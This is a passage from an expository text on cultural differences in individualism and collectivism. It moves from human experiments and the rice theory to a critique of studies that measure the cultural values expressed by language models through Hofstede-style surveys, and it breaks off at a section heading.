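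Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008), in *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, suggested that East Asians might like the unusual pen just as much but hesitate to take the only one. Let *b* be how much someone would enjoy having that pen, *p* the chance that taking it will offend somebody, and *C* the cost of giving offence. It is then safer to take a common pen if

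$$pC > b$$

In a society where people rarely change their friends or employers, someone whose group excludes her may not find another, so *C* is large. Playing safe can become a habit that people follow whenever they are unsure how others will react.

To test this, Yamagishi and colleagues asked 55 Japanese and 50 American students to imagine the choice in several situations. When the description was vague, 53 percent of the Japanese and 70 percent of the Americans said they would take the unusual pen. When they imagined choosing last, after four other people, the figures were 71 and 72 percent, and the results were almost the same when they imagined buying a pen in a shop. When they imagined choosing first, the Americans became as cautious as the Japanese.

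These were answers about imaginary choices, so they share some of the weaknesses of questionnaires. Yamagishi and colleagues then offered real pens to 654 Japanese students. The students took the unusual pen less often when the experimenter was present, and also after playing games in which other players could see their actions. Both effects were small, at 0.09 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. The difference between Americans and Japanese was 0.23 on the same scale, with 63 percent of 30 Americans and 35 percent of 126 Japanese taking the unusual pen in front of the experimenter. None of the Americans chose in private, so the experiment with real pens does not show that the difference disappears when nobody is watching. Fear of other people's reactions probably explains part of the difference.

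The claim that East Asians prefer the common pen is also doubtful. The Japanese students chose the single unusual pen out of five 35 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. They therefore favoured it too, though less strongly than the Americans did.

Otterbring, Bhatnagar and Folwarczny (2022), in *Selecting the special or choosing the common?*, repeated the test online with 499 Americans and 230 Chinese. Among the Americans, 62.5 percent chose the unusual pen. Among the Chinese, 50 percent did, the same share that random clicking would produce. The association between country and choice was 0.12, compared with 0.52 in the 1999 study. Otterbring and colleagues think economic growth and global media may have made Chinese people more individualist. But their Chinese participants all answered in English, and everyone chose between the words "green" and "orange"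 rather than between real pens.

### Advertisements and popular books

Researchers also study cultural differences in what people publish. In 2008, the psychologists Beth Morling and Marika Lamoreaux combined studies of "cultural products", such as advertisements and popular books. Researchers might count how many advertisements promise that a buyer will stand out and how many promise that her family will benefit. They found that products from Western countries, mostly the United States, were more individualist and less collectivist than products from South Korea, Japan, China and Mexico.

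The differences were larger than those Oyserman and colleagues had found with questionnaires, which Language Log's *How to turn Americans into Asians (or vice versa)* puts at roughly half a standard deviation. Culture does not necessarily affect advertisements more than it affects people, however. An effect size is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group, and advertisements may vary less than people do because a few agencies and editors decide what appears. If the gap were 0.5 points in both cases, and the standard deviation were 1 among people but 0.6 among advertisements, the effect sizes would be 0.5 and 0.83.

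Cultural products such as advertisements are good evidence of the messages people see every day, but weaker evidence of what those people value, because an advertisement reflects an agency's guess about its customers. Otterbring and colleagues cite a finding that Chinese advertisements aimed at younger people are more individualist than those aimed at older people. An average for all Chinese advertisements would therefore depend on which magazines a researcher sampled.

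### The rice theory

Talhelm, who later developed the concept of responsibilism, proposed that one reason countries came to differ culturally was the crop people's ancestors grew. Before modern machinery, growing rice in flooded fields took about twice as many hours as growing wheat, according to *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores*, so rice farmers exchanged labour with their neighbours. They also shared irrigation systems. Talhelm told Vermont Public's *Rice Theory* (2014) that families had to flood and drain their fields at the same time, and that anyone who flooded too early would anger the neighbours. Wheat farmers could rely on rain and do more of the work alone.

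In 2014, Talhelm and colleagues tested the theory on 1,162 Han Chinese students from the rice-growing south and the wheat-growing north. They used three tasks, none of which asked people to rate themselves:

- Drawing a diagram of one's friends, with a circle for each person. Researchers measure how much larger people draw themselves than others.
- Choosing which two of three things belong together. A rabbit and a carrot go together because rabbits eat carrots, and a rabbit and a cat because both are animals. Psychologists call the habit of pairing things by their relationship holistic thought.
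- Deciding how to reward or punish a friend and a stranger who had been honest or dishonest in an imaginary business deal.

Students from wheat provinces drew themselves about 1.5 millimetres larger than their friends, while students from rice provinces drew everyone about the same size. The rice-province students also paired things by their relationship more often and favoured friends more.

Comparing regions of one country rules out differences in national government and in much of the school system. But northern and southern China also differ in climate, history, the strength of family clans and, to some extent, genetics, and any of these differences could have produced the result.

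### Two state farms in Ningxia

A later study ruled out most of these alternative explanations. In the mid-1950s, the Chinese government founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. Lianhu is low enough to irrigate from the Yellow River, so it grows rice, while Qukou, most of which is 50 to 100 metres above the river, grows wheat. Over the years, the government sent army veterans, educated young people and other citizens to both farms with little regard for where they came from. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 farmers, only one of whom was born in a province that mainly grows rice. The table gives the correlation between which farm people lived on and their results on each task.

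| Task | Rice farmers, compared with wheat farmers | Correlation | Size compared with earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing oneself and one's family | Drew themselves less large | 0.18 | About two-thirds of the gap between Britain and Japan |
| Drawing oneself and one's friends | No significant difference | 0.07 | – |
| Rewarding and punishing | Favoured the friend more | 0.18 | About half the gap between the United States and Singapore |
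| Pairing things | Used relationships more often | 0.15 | 28 percent of the gap between southern and northern China |

In an ordinary comparison, sociable people might have moved to rice villages because they liked working with others. If chance decides who goes where, the two groups should start out with similar genes, upbringing and values on average. Any later difference must then come from something about the farms. Lianhu and Qukou also have almost the same temperature and rainfall, and a shared administration introduced policies on both at about the same time.

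About 38 percent of the participants from the rice farm had not grown rice that year, because a water shortage forces the farm to rotate its crops. They had much the same results as their neighbours. The difference therefore seems to come from the community's customs, and it formed within about 70 years.

However, sending people to farms at random does not make the farms alike. With only two farms, the effect of rice can't be separated from the effects of other differences between Lianhu and Qukou, such as a popular manager or a better school. Even on the tasks with the clearest results, the farm accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation between people. If differences between villages, whatever their cause, accounted for 6 percent of the variation on such tasks, two villages picked at random would typically differ by this much. Testing a second pair of farms would therefore be more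 useful than testing another thousand farmers on the same two.

The results also vary in strength. The correlation on the pairing task was only 0.04 before Talhelm and Dong adjusted for differences such as age and mothers' education. On the reward task, the clearest difference was that rice farmers punished the dishonest stranger more harshly. This fits Talhelm's concept of responsibilism, in which duties stop at close relationships. The farms are better evidence than the 2014 comparison that rice farming can change how people treat one another, but they cannot show how much of the gap between East Asia and the West is due to rice farming.

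### The Global Collectivism Index

Public records cover whole populations and show what people do outside a laboratory. In 1999, Joseph Vandello and Dov Cohen ranked American states on collectivism using figures such as the share of people who lived alone, the share who carpooled to work and the ratio of divorces to marriages. In 2022, Brett Pelham and colleagues extended this approach to most of the world with the Global Collectivism Index, which uses indicators such as living arrangements and birth rates. A country ranks as more collectivist if, for example, more of its people live with relatives.

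Japan and the United States have the same score on the index and nearly the same scores in several attitude surveys, partly because of living arrangements. In 2020, 38 percent of Japanese households and about 28 percent of American ones had only one person. Some of the Japanese who live alone are young people who wanted a place of their own, but others are widows whose children had to move away for work. The census counts them all the same way, although a widow who speaks to her daughter every evening and expects to move in with her one day is hardly an individualist in Hofstede's sense.

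Wealth also complicates these measures, because people need money to live alone or get divorced. ScienceBlog's *Individualistic practices and values increasing around the world* reports that economic development is an especially strong predictor of growing individualism within countries. Talhelm's team addressed this problem in an index for 356 Chinese prefectures, with data going back to 1982. *New Collectivism Index Offers Dataset for Exploring Regional Differences* reports a correlation of 0.04 between collectivism and income per head across provinces in the latest data. At most, the two shared 30 percent of their variation. Such an index can therefore measure more than wealth within China, but differences in wealth between countries are much larger.

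Japan and the United States differ widely in other records. In *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit*, Ren, Su and colleagues (2016) counted how many authors were listed on papers published in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* between 2002 and 2011. They suspected that scientists in collectivist countries more often add a colleague who contributed little, to repay a favour or avoid giving offence. Across 21 countries, the average number of authors correlated at −0.53 with Hofstede's individualism scores. Japanese papers averaged 10.0 authors, South Korean papers 8.6, Chinese papers 8.1 and American papers 4.9.

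Long lists of authors may just mean that more people did the work, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. India also had the shortest lists, averaging 2.5 authors, although its individualism score is well below the American one. The median Indian paper had a single author, which suggests that the count included commentaries as well as reports of experiments.

### Deciding which behaviour counts as collectivist

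Studying behaviour can show what people do when it requires some sacrifice. A survey can find that most people think families should care for ageing parents, but only records or observation can show how many do. Whether they wanted to is still unclear. A daughter who lives with her parents out of duty and one who cannot afford the rent elsewhere look the same in a census. Yamagishi's approach of changing the situation and seeing whether people behave differently is a better way to tell them apart.

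Researchers choosing which behaviour to study often know in advance which results they consider plausible. Talhelm and Dong deliberately chose tasks that had already distinguished East from West, which was reasonable because they wanted to know whether rice farming produces the same kinds of difference. But results from such tasks cannot also be evidence that East Asians are more collectivist. Using chopsticks separates Japanese from Americans almost perfectly, but it does not measure loyalty. Pairing a rabbit with a carrot has no obvious connection with loyalty either, so treating it as a sign of collectivism needs support beyond the fact that more Chinese than Americans do it. The same applies to living alone, which is part of Talhelm's index for China and also one of the facts he used to validate his responsibilism scale.

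Vignoles and colleagues criticised the habit of blaming the method for unwelcome results in research on self-construals. This is just as tempting in research on behaviour. Depending on what they already believe about Japan, people can cite its long lists of authors as evidence of collectivism or its one-person households as evidence against it.

A safer approach is to start from a definition and work out what it predicts before looking at any country's results. If collectivism means loyalty to an in-group, people in collectivist countries should conform much more to friends than to strangers, and the difference should be smaller in individualist countries. Researchers could test this by running the same experiment in twenty countries, including some outside East Asia and the West. The prediction could easily fail, since the few Japanese experiments that compared friends with strangers have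 had conflicting results.

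## Hofstede's questionnaire and similar surveys given to language models

Language models can answer questionnaires written for people, so researchers who wanted to know whose values ChatGPT expressed began by giving it Hofstede's. In most such studies, the models' answers are closest to those from the United States or other rich Western countries. This broad result has held across different surveys and models. Exact figures, such as a model's individualism score or its distance from a country, are much less reliable because they depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and calculate the scores.

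Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe two early examples in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). In 2023, Yong Cao and colleagues put questions from the Values Survey Module to ChatGPT and found that its answers fitted American culture best. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place five of OpenAI's models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, where they fell near English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Tao's team also tried cultural prompting, instructing a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. This often brought the answers closer to that country's, but sometimes it had no effect or made the match worse.

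### Measuring a model's distance from the United States

In December 2025, Luther and Brown used VSM 2013 to compare six models with the United States and China. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and V3.1). The method had five steps:

1. They wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before any question. The basic version was "You are an average person answering a survey question." Two other versions added that the person came from the United States or from China.
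2. They put the 24 questions to each model in English and in Chinese. Three system prompts and two languages made six conditions per model.
3. They collected 20 complete questionnaires in each condition and treated them as 20 respondents from one country. This came to 17,280 answers.
4. They averaged the answers and calculated a score on each of the six dimensions with the VSM 2013 formulas.
5. They added up the differences between these scores and a country's original scores, ignoring their signs.

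If $s_k$ is the model's score on dimension *k* and $h_k$ is the country's, the distance is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{6} |s_k - h_k|$$

The table works this out for GPT-5, questioned in English without a nationality.

| Dimension | GPT-5 | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 22.5 | 40 | 17.5 |
| Individualism | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| Masculinity | 65.75 | 62 | 3.75 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 26.25 | 46 | 19.75 |
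| Long-term orientation | 45.25 | 26 | 19.25 |
| Indulgence | 78.5 | 68 | 10.5 |
| Total | | | 76.75 |

GPT-5 was 222.75 points from China, almost as far as the United States is (236). Luther and Brown called up to 90 points a strong alignment and 90 to 120 a soft alignment. When prompted in English without a nationality, four of the six models aligned strongly with the United States: DeepSeek-V3 (68.5), DeepSeek-V3.1 (76.25), GPT-5 and GPT-4o (86.5). GPT-4.1 was 155 points from the United States. GPT-4 was 191.75 points from the United States and closer to China (127.75). The two DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in every condition, so Luther and Brown concluded that the bias does not depend on where a company builds its model.

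The distances are suspect because the smallest one from the United States in the whole study, 63.25, came from DeepSeek-V3 when it answered in Chinese as an average person *from China*. It scored 97 on individualism in that condition, compared with 80 when it answered in Chinese as an American.

### Why 85 is not a position among countries

Luther and Brown chose the constants in the VSM 2013 formulas so that the scores from all 36 conditions would centre on 50. On individualism, the lowest score was −6 (GPT-5 answering in English as a Chinese person) and the highest was 106 (DeepSeek-V3.1 answering in English as an American), which puts the midpoint at 50. If they had left out the lowest-scoring condition, the next lowest score would have been 9.75 and the midpoint about 58. They would then have lowered every individualism score by 8 points, and GPT-5 would have scored 77 with the same answers.

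The 85 therefore compares GPT-5 with 35 other sets of answers from language models. Comparing it with countries would require the constants used in the published country scores, which nobody has reported. *LLMs and Cultural Values* calls comparisons of absolute scores impossible for this reason. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that the scores of the models they tested varied too widely for any constant to bring them all between 0 and 100, so they left the constants at zero.

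The manual's rule about matched samples forbids the comparison anyway, since GPT-5 has no age or occupation to match with those of IBM engineers in 1970. The manual also warns against comparing new scores with published ones, even when all respondents are human. Luther and Brown followed the manual's minimum of 20 respondents, but that rule is meant for people who differ from one another, and 20 answers from one model are more like one person answering 20 times.

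They tried to vary the answers by setting the temperature to 2, since a higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely answers more often. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "2" nine times out of ten and "3" once. At a temperature of 2, the odds drop to their square root, from 9:1 to 3:1, and the average answer rises from 2.10 to 2.25. The individualism formula multiplies each average by 35, so this would shift the score by about 5 points. Random answers cannot explain the high individualism scores, though. If a model picked every answer at random, the averages would all be about 3 and would cancel out in the formula, leaving only the constant, 11.5.

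A high temperature probably does not make a model's answers nearly as varied as those of a human population. DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions, which suggests that its simulated respondents answered the four questions behind that score almost identically, whatever their language or supposed nationality.

Luther and Brown also reworded some questions so that the models would answer them, changing "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". Direct questions can cause problems. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure time was in its life, it sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI has no need of leisure. But the reworded questions measure beliefs about other people. If GPT-5 answers that the average person is happy, that is little evidence of its own values.

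Even a perfect procedure for giving VSM 2013 to language models would not fix the weaknesses of the questionnaire itself. Its individualism and power distance questions did not form consistent scales when Gerlach and Eriksson gave them to people in 57 countries.

### Comparing the same answers with 91 and with 60

A researcher who overlooks all of this still has to choose which American score to use. GPT-5's individualism score of 85 is 6 points below the original score for the United States (91) and 25 points above the revised one (60). To match the model to American users, a developer would make it slightly more individualist using the original score, but considerably less so using the revised one.

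The choice also changes which model looks most American. The last column below replaces 91 with 60 and leaves the rest of Luther and Brown's calculation unchanged.

| Model | Individualism score | Distance using 91 | Distance using 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 68.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104.25 | 76.25 | 107.25 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 76.75 | 95.75 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 |

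GPT-4o moves from last place to first, and the other three no longer count as strongly aligned. The Culture Factor has also replaced its long-term orientation scores, so using its current figures throughout would change the distances again.

Neither column is a sound measurement, because both American individualism scores come mostly from questions that Luther and Brown did not ask. Researchers who report a model's distance from "Hofstede's score" should at least state which score they used and check whether their conclusion holds with the other.

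### Comparing a model with itself

The constants cancel out when researchers compare two sets of answers from the same model. The next table does this with Luther and Brown's individualism scores for questions in English. The last column shows how much more individualist each model's answers were when it answered as an American than as a Chinese person.

| Model | No nationality | As an American | As a Chinese person | American minus Chinese |
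|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 86.75 | −6 | 92.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104.25 | 106 | 43 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 55.25 | 9.75 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78 | 81.5 | 46.5 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 51.75 | 53.5 | 34.25 | 19.25 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 51.75 | 43 | 8.75 |

All six models gave more individualist answers when answering as an American than when answering as a Chinese person. When they were given no nationality, their answers were closer to their American ones than to their Chinese ones. This was true even of GPT-4, which had looked closer to China on the total distance. This is better evidence of an American default than the distances are, at least for questions in English. But the gap between the American and Chinese answers ranged from 9 to 93 points across the models, compared with 71 points between the two countries' original scores.

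*Calibrated to Whom?* applies this approach to all six dimensions. Bushra Asseri and Abdulaziz Asseri tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They described 12 Saudi respondents and 12 American ones of matching age and gender, asked the questions in English and Arabic, and phrased the request in eight ways. The table shows the average difference between JEV's Saudi and American answers when asked in English, next to the difference between the two countries' scores.

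| Dimension | JEV, Saudi minus American | Country scores, Saudi minus American |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +36.8 | +55 |
| Individualism | −73.6 | −66 |
| Masculinity | +9.6 | −2 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +15.5 | +34 |
| Long-term orientation | −33.0 | +10 |
| Indulgence | −43.2 | −16 |

Asseri and Asseri summarised the match with two numbers. If **d** is JEV's list of six differences and **h** is the list from the country scores, these are

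$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}, \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}$$

The share measures how far JEV's answers move in the expected direction, here 87 percent of the distance to the target. The discrepancy measures how far they end up from the target, here 62 percent of the original distance. The discrepancy is large despite the high share because the answers also move in other directions, mostly on long-term orientation, where JEV had the two countries the wrong way round. Reporting only the share would make the model look like a good substitute for Saudi respondents.

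In Arabic the share fell to 62 percent. The language of the questions caused most of the drop, while the language of the sentence describing the respondent made little difference. Asked in English whether employees should ever break a company's rules, JEV gave stricter answers as a Saudi than as an American, but in Arabic its answers in the two roles were nearly the same. This may be a quirk of the Arabic wording, since Asseri and Asseri used only one translation.

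Age affected the scores nearly as much as nationality did. When JEV answered as an older Saudi, its individualism score was 58 points lower than when it answered as a young one. Asseri and Asseri call such contrasts stereotyped. Without survey data from older and young Saudis, nobody can tell how much of the 58-point gap is exaggeration.

### What cultural prompting changes

Cultural prompting changes the answers. In Luther and Brown's study, telling the models in English that they were Chinese reduced their combined distance from China by 30 percent. Asking the questions in Chinese, without naming a country, reduced it by only 15 percent. Naming the United States in English did not help, because most of the models' answers were already close to the American scores.

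In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, a companion study from the same month, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models with six nationalities and raised the number of simulated respondents to 50 per condition, this time asking only in English. Without a nationality, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Llama 3.1 aligned strongly with Iran, India and France at once. A measure that strongly matches one model to three such different countries cannot be very precise. Among models that appear in both studies, the distance from the United States fell from 76 to 52 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 155 to 108 for GPT-4.1, but rose from 69 to 97 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of this change probably comes from the constants, which Luther and Brown had to choose again for the new set of conditions.

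Cultural prompting reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models. The reduction was largest for Mistral Large, which had started furthest away. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24 percent, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1 moved further from the named country in five of six cases.

The models' most revealing failure was with France. When they answered as French people, their combined distance from France grew by 14 percent, and each model was closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates the models' picture of the West. The models' power distance scores suggest a more specific explanation. They gave democracies lower power distances than other countries. That rule works for the Netherlands but not for France, which combines high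 power distance with high individualism. If the models applied the rule to France, they reproduced the usual contrast between the West and the rest and missed the exception that makes a separate power distance score useful.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that naming a country in the prompt made models' answers match those of its people better than using its language did. They gave ten models 63 questions from VSM 2013 and the World Values Survey in 11 languages, and correlated the answers with those of people in the corresponding countries. Correlations do not depend on the constants, so this evidence is stronger than that from the distances. Combining the country's language with its name worked no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers remained closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The later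 national surveys also put Japan close to the United States.

Some of the shift in models' answers towards a particular country consists of clichés. Asked to picture an ideal job as a Dutch person, Google's Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama opened several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

Cultural prompting can also make countries look too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models' Hofstede profiles for many countries and finds that they cluster near the middle of almost every dimension, while the human scores are much more spread out. Such a model will look well aligned with any country whose scores are average. GPT-5's answers instead exaggerated the gap between Americans and Chinese, so no single correction would suit every model.

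The form of the request also affects newer models' answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Some prompts told the model which country its user came from, some told it to play a person from that country, and others asked it to forecast how people there would answer. Asking for a forecast was the most reliable way to move three of the four models towards the human answers. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and material rewards at work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained hard. Because forecasting tests a model's information about a country, a model could forecast Egyptian answers perfectly and still give an Egyptian user the advice it would give an American.

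### Noise compared with differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. They gave 12 models the ten questions that Tao and colleagues had used, in English, and calculated three standard deviations for each question:

- $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the variation when the same model answers exactly the same prompt ten times.
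- $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation across 30 versions of the system prompt, which differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in small details such as "person" or "individual".
- $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the variation between the average answers of the different models.

The noise-to-signal ratio for one model and one question is

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

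When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. One question was whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), a matter of indifference (2) or a bad thing (3). For Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, repeating the prompt gave a standard deviation of 0.71 and rewording it gave 0.57. The models' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.59, so the ratio is (0.71 + 0.57) / 0.59, or about 2.2. A single answer from Phi3-Mini is therefore weak evidence of how its view of authority compares with other models'. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so its ratio on this question was 0.

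Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 combinations of model and question, and it exceeded 1 in 49 of them. The median was 0.87. Questions about abortion were among the least reliable. Those about respect for authority were among the most reliable, although a third of the models still had a ratio above 1 on them. A change in tone alone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between real countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B.

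Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures differences between models. If all 12 models consistently answered like Swedes, those differences would be tiny and the ratios could be very large, even though the models clearly resembled Swedes. The ratio also describes a single answer. Averaging over many repetitions and wordings removes much of the noise, just as averaging over many people does for countries. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise, which gives a deliberately high figure. If the two are independent, the usual way to combine them is $\sqrt{0.71^2 + 0.57^2} = 0.91$, which would lower Phi3-Mini's ratio to about 1.5.

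The Western clustering persisted despite this noise. Two models refused too many questions for Nguyen and Ahmad to place them on the map, but the other ten, including four from Chinese companies, all fell in its self-expression half. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for OpenAI's models. Friendly and combative prompts on average pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values, so a different tone would not have reversed the finding.

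Nine of the 12 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and two of the other three, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were older models. The ratios may therefore be weak evidence about the best current models. But size did not reliably predict the ratio: GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, had none above 1. The only recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a ratio above 1 on just one question, but Nguyen and Ahmad could not measure its random variation properly. Its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of 29 rewordings of the question.

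Another problem is that some models refuse to answer questions that are among the best at distinguishing countries on the map. Llama 3.1-8B did not answer those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, did not answer the one on national pride. As developers train models to avoid giving opinions on contested subjects, these surveys will lose some of their most informative answers.

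Developers' commercial aims, as well as American training data, could explain the clustering. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most subjects and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. Developers everywhere have commercial reasons to want a model that is moderate and doesn't condemn its users. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, accepting homosexuality counts towards self-expression values and accepting abortion towards secular-rational ones, so such a model will tend to land near countries like the Netherlands even if nobody intended that. These studies don't separate the effect of the training text from that of the later tuning.

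### Stability and steering

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so an effect of question format could be mistaken for a national difference.

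A language model's apparent preference can disappear when a survey adds a neutral option. GPT-4o seemed to value some nationalities above others when Khan and colleagues made it choose between saving lives in different countries, but it chose "no preference" every time once they added that option.

They also had models choose between paired job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The role the model was given (hiring manager, career coach or applicant) significantly changed its preference on individualism, but not on power distance. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a stability check on one dimension covers the others.

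Khan and colleagues tested steering by using cultural prompting and comparing the models' answers with those of the 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had optimised using examples of human answers, it was 1.94 times. They concluded that people from any other country would stand in for a country's people better than a model does.

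That conclusion is too strong for the lower figure. A country's result summarises many people's answers, while a model gives one answer to each question. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by √2 × 0.114 = 0.16 on a question. Answers within a country might plausibly have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a random citizen would typically be 0.3 away from the country's average, nearly twice the distance between two countries. A real Brazilian would therefore represent Brazil poorly by this test. The ratio of 6.14 is far too high to explain this way, and shows that a prompt that worked in one study can fail badly in another.

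### Whether questionnaires are evidence of cultural alignment at all

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that using survey statistics to test a model's cultural alignment goes "astray", because what a group regards as its culture often has nothing to do with the categories in a survey. For instance, Portuguese people love fado music whatever their education. They add that if a culture is a set of average answers, a model can match only one culture at a time.

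One proposed alternative to these surveys is to ask models what anyone who grew up in a country would know, without naming the country. One such test has 327 questions in European Portuguese, such as which town is the capital of stone soup. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36 percent right, but 78 percent when the system prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context. It therefore knew many of the answers but did not infer the context from the language alone. A version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese scored 40 percent without the hint, compared with 26 percent for the original. The test can therefore detect whether a model assumes a Portuguese context by default, which is close to what a Portuguese user would notice.

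But Hofstede defined culture in terms of values, and factual questions about things like stone soup do not measure those. If the engineer with the job offer lived in Lisbon, a model could name the town and still treat her parents' objection exactly as it would in Chicago. The fado example shows that people of different social classes in one country can share a taste, but it gives no reason to think that average values are the same in every country. The complaint that a model matches only one culture applies to its default answers, but researchers who use cultural prompting are testing whether it can match several.

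Khan and colleagues, whose work helped show how unstable the answers are, say that it does not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". The evidence supports them on the general direction of the default answers. Most teams have found answers nearer to those of rich Western countries, and because they used different questions, models and wordings, this is unlikely to be an artefact of one questionnaire. A claim that one model is 10 points more individualist than another, or 77 points from the United States, needs far more support than any of these studies provides.

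A more serious objection is that few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. A model that rates time for family life "of utmost importance" on a five-point scale might still tell the engineer to take the job in the distant city and phone her grandmother on Sundays. Its survey answers are good evidence about its advice only if the two correlate, which researchers can check only by studying the advice.

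## The values expressed in AI advice and other generated text

A chatbot's advice can favour one set of values without mentioning values. Researchers have therefore begun to study what models recommend, how they respond to personal dilemmas and which side they take in public debates. The results suggest that models' advice tends to favour personal choice and changes when users say where they are from. Nobody has yet shown convincingly how much the advice differs from the values of people in a particular country.

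### The same question in English and Chinese

For a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), they collected 100 answers to each test in English and 100 in Chinese.

Some tests measured social orientation, or whether someone puts personal goals or the group first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. They also chose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, to show how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues. Both models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese, including circles with more overlap.

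The other tests concerned cognitive style. When prompted in Chinese, the models more often attributed people's behaviour to their circumstances, and rated it more likely that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers. They also more often rejected logically valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. These habits of thought, like pairing a rabbit with a carrot, have no obvious connection with loyalty to a group.

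The researchers then asked GPT-4 which of two slogans an insurance company should use, "Your future, your peace of mind" or "Your family's future, your promise". It leaned towards the first in English and the second in Chinese. Such a request is closer to ordinary use than a rating scale, but the result is ambiguous evidence about the model's values. A request in Chinese suggests that the customers are Chinese, and a human consultant who preferred the first slogan might still recommend the second for them. Bilingual people's answers also change with language. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese–English bilinguals expressed more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read about a situation in English than when they read about it in Chinese.

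Zhang and Lu told Dolan (2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*) that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". That comparison can mislead because a model's repeated answers probably vary less than different people's answers do, so a small gap between averages can count as a large effect, as with advertisements.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight newer models and found that the language of the prompt made little difference. Their study was not a direct replication, though, because Lu's team had not released its test items. Sun and Wang replaced the collectivism scales with descriptions of situations, such as a conflict between two people, and asked how likely the relationship was to improve. This measures optimism more than collectivism. In the test about explaining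 behaviour, they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu's team had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the instruction could have hidden an effect of prompt language.

Sun and Wang's test with the overlapping circles came closest to repeating the original study. Only ERNIE's choices changed with the language, but the test had just four questions. The effect may well be weaker in newer models, but these experiments do not refute the result for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5.

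### Ten dilemmas, ten countries and three models

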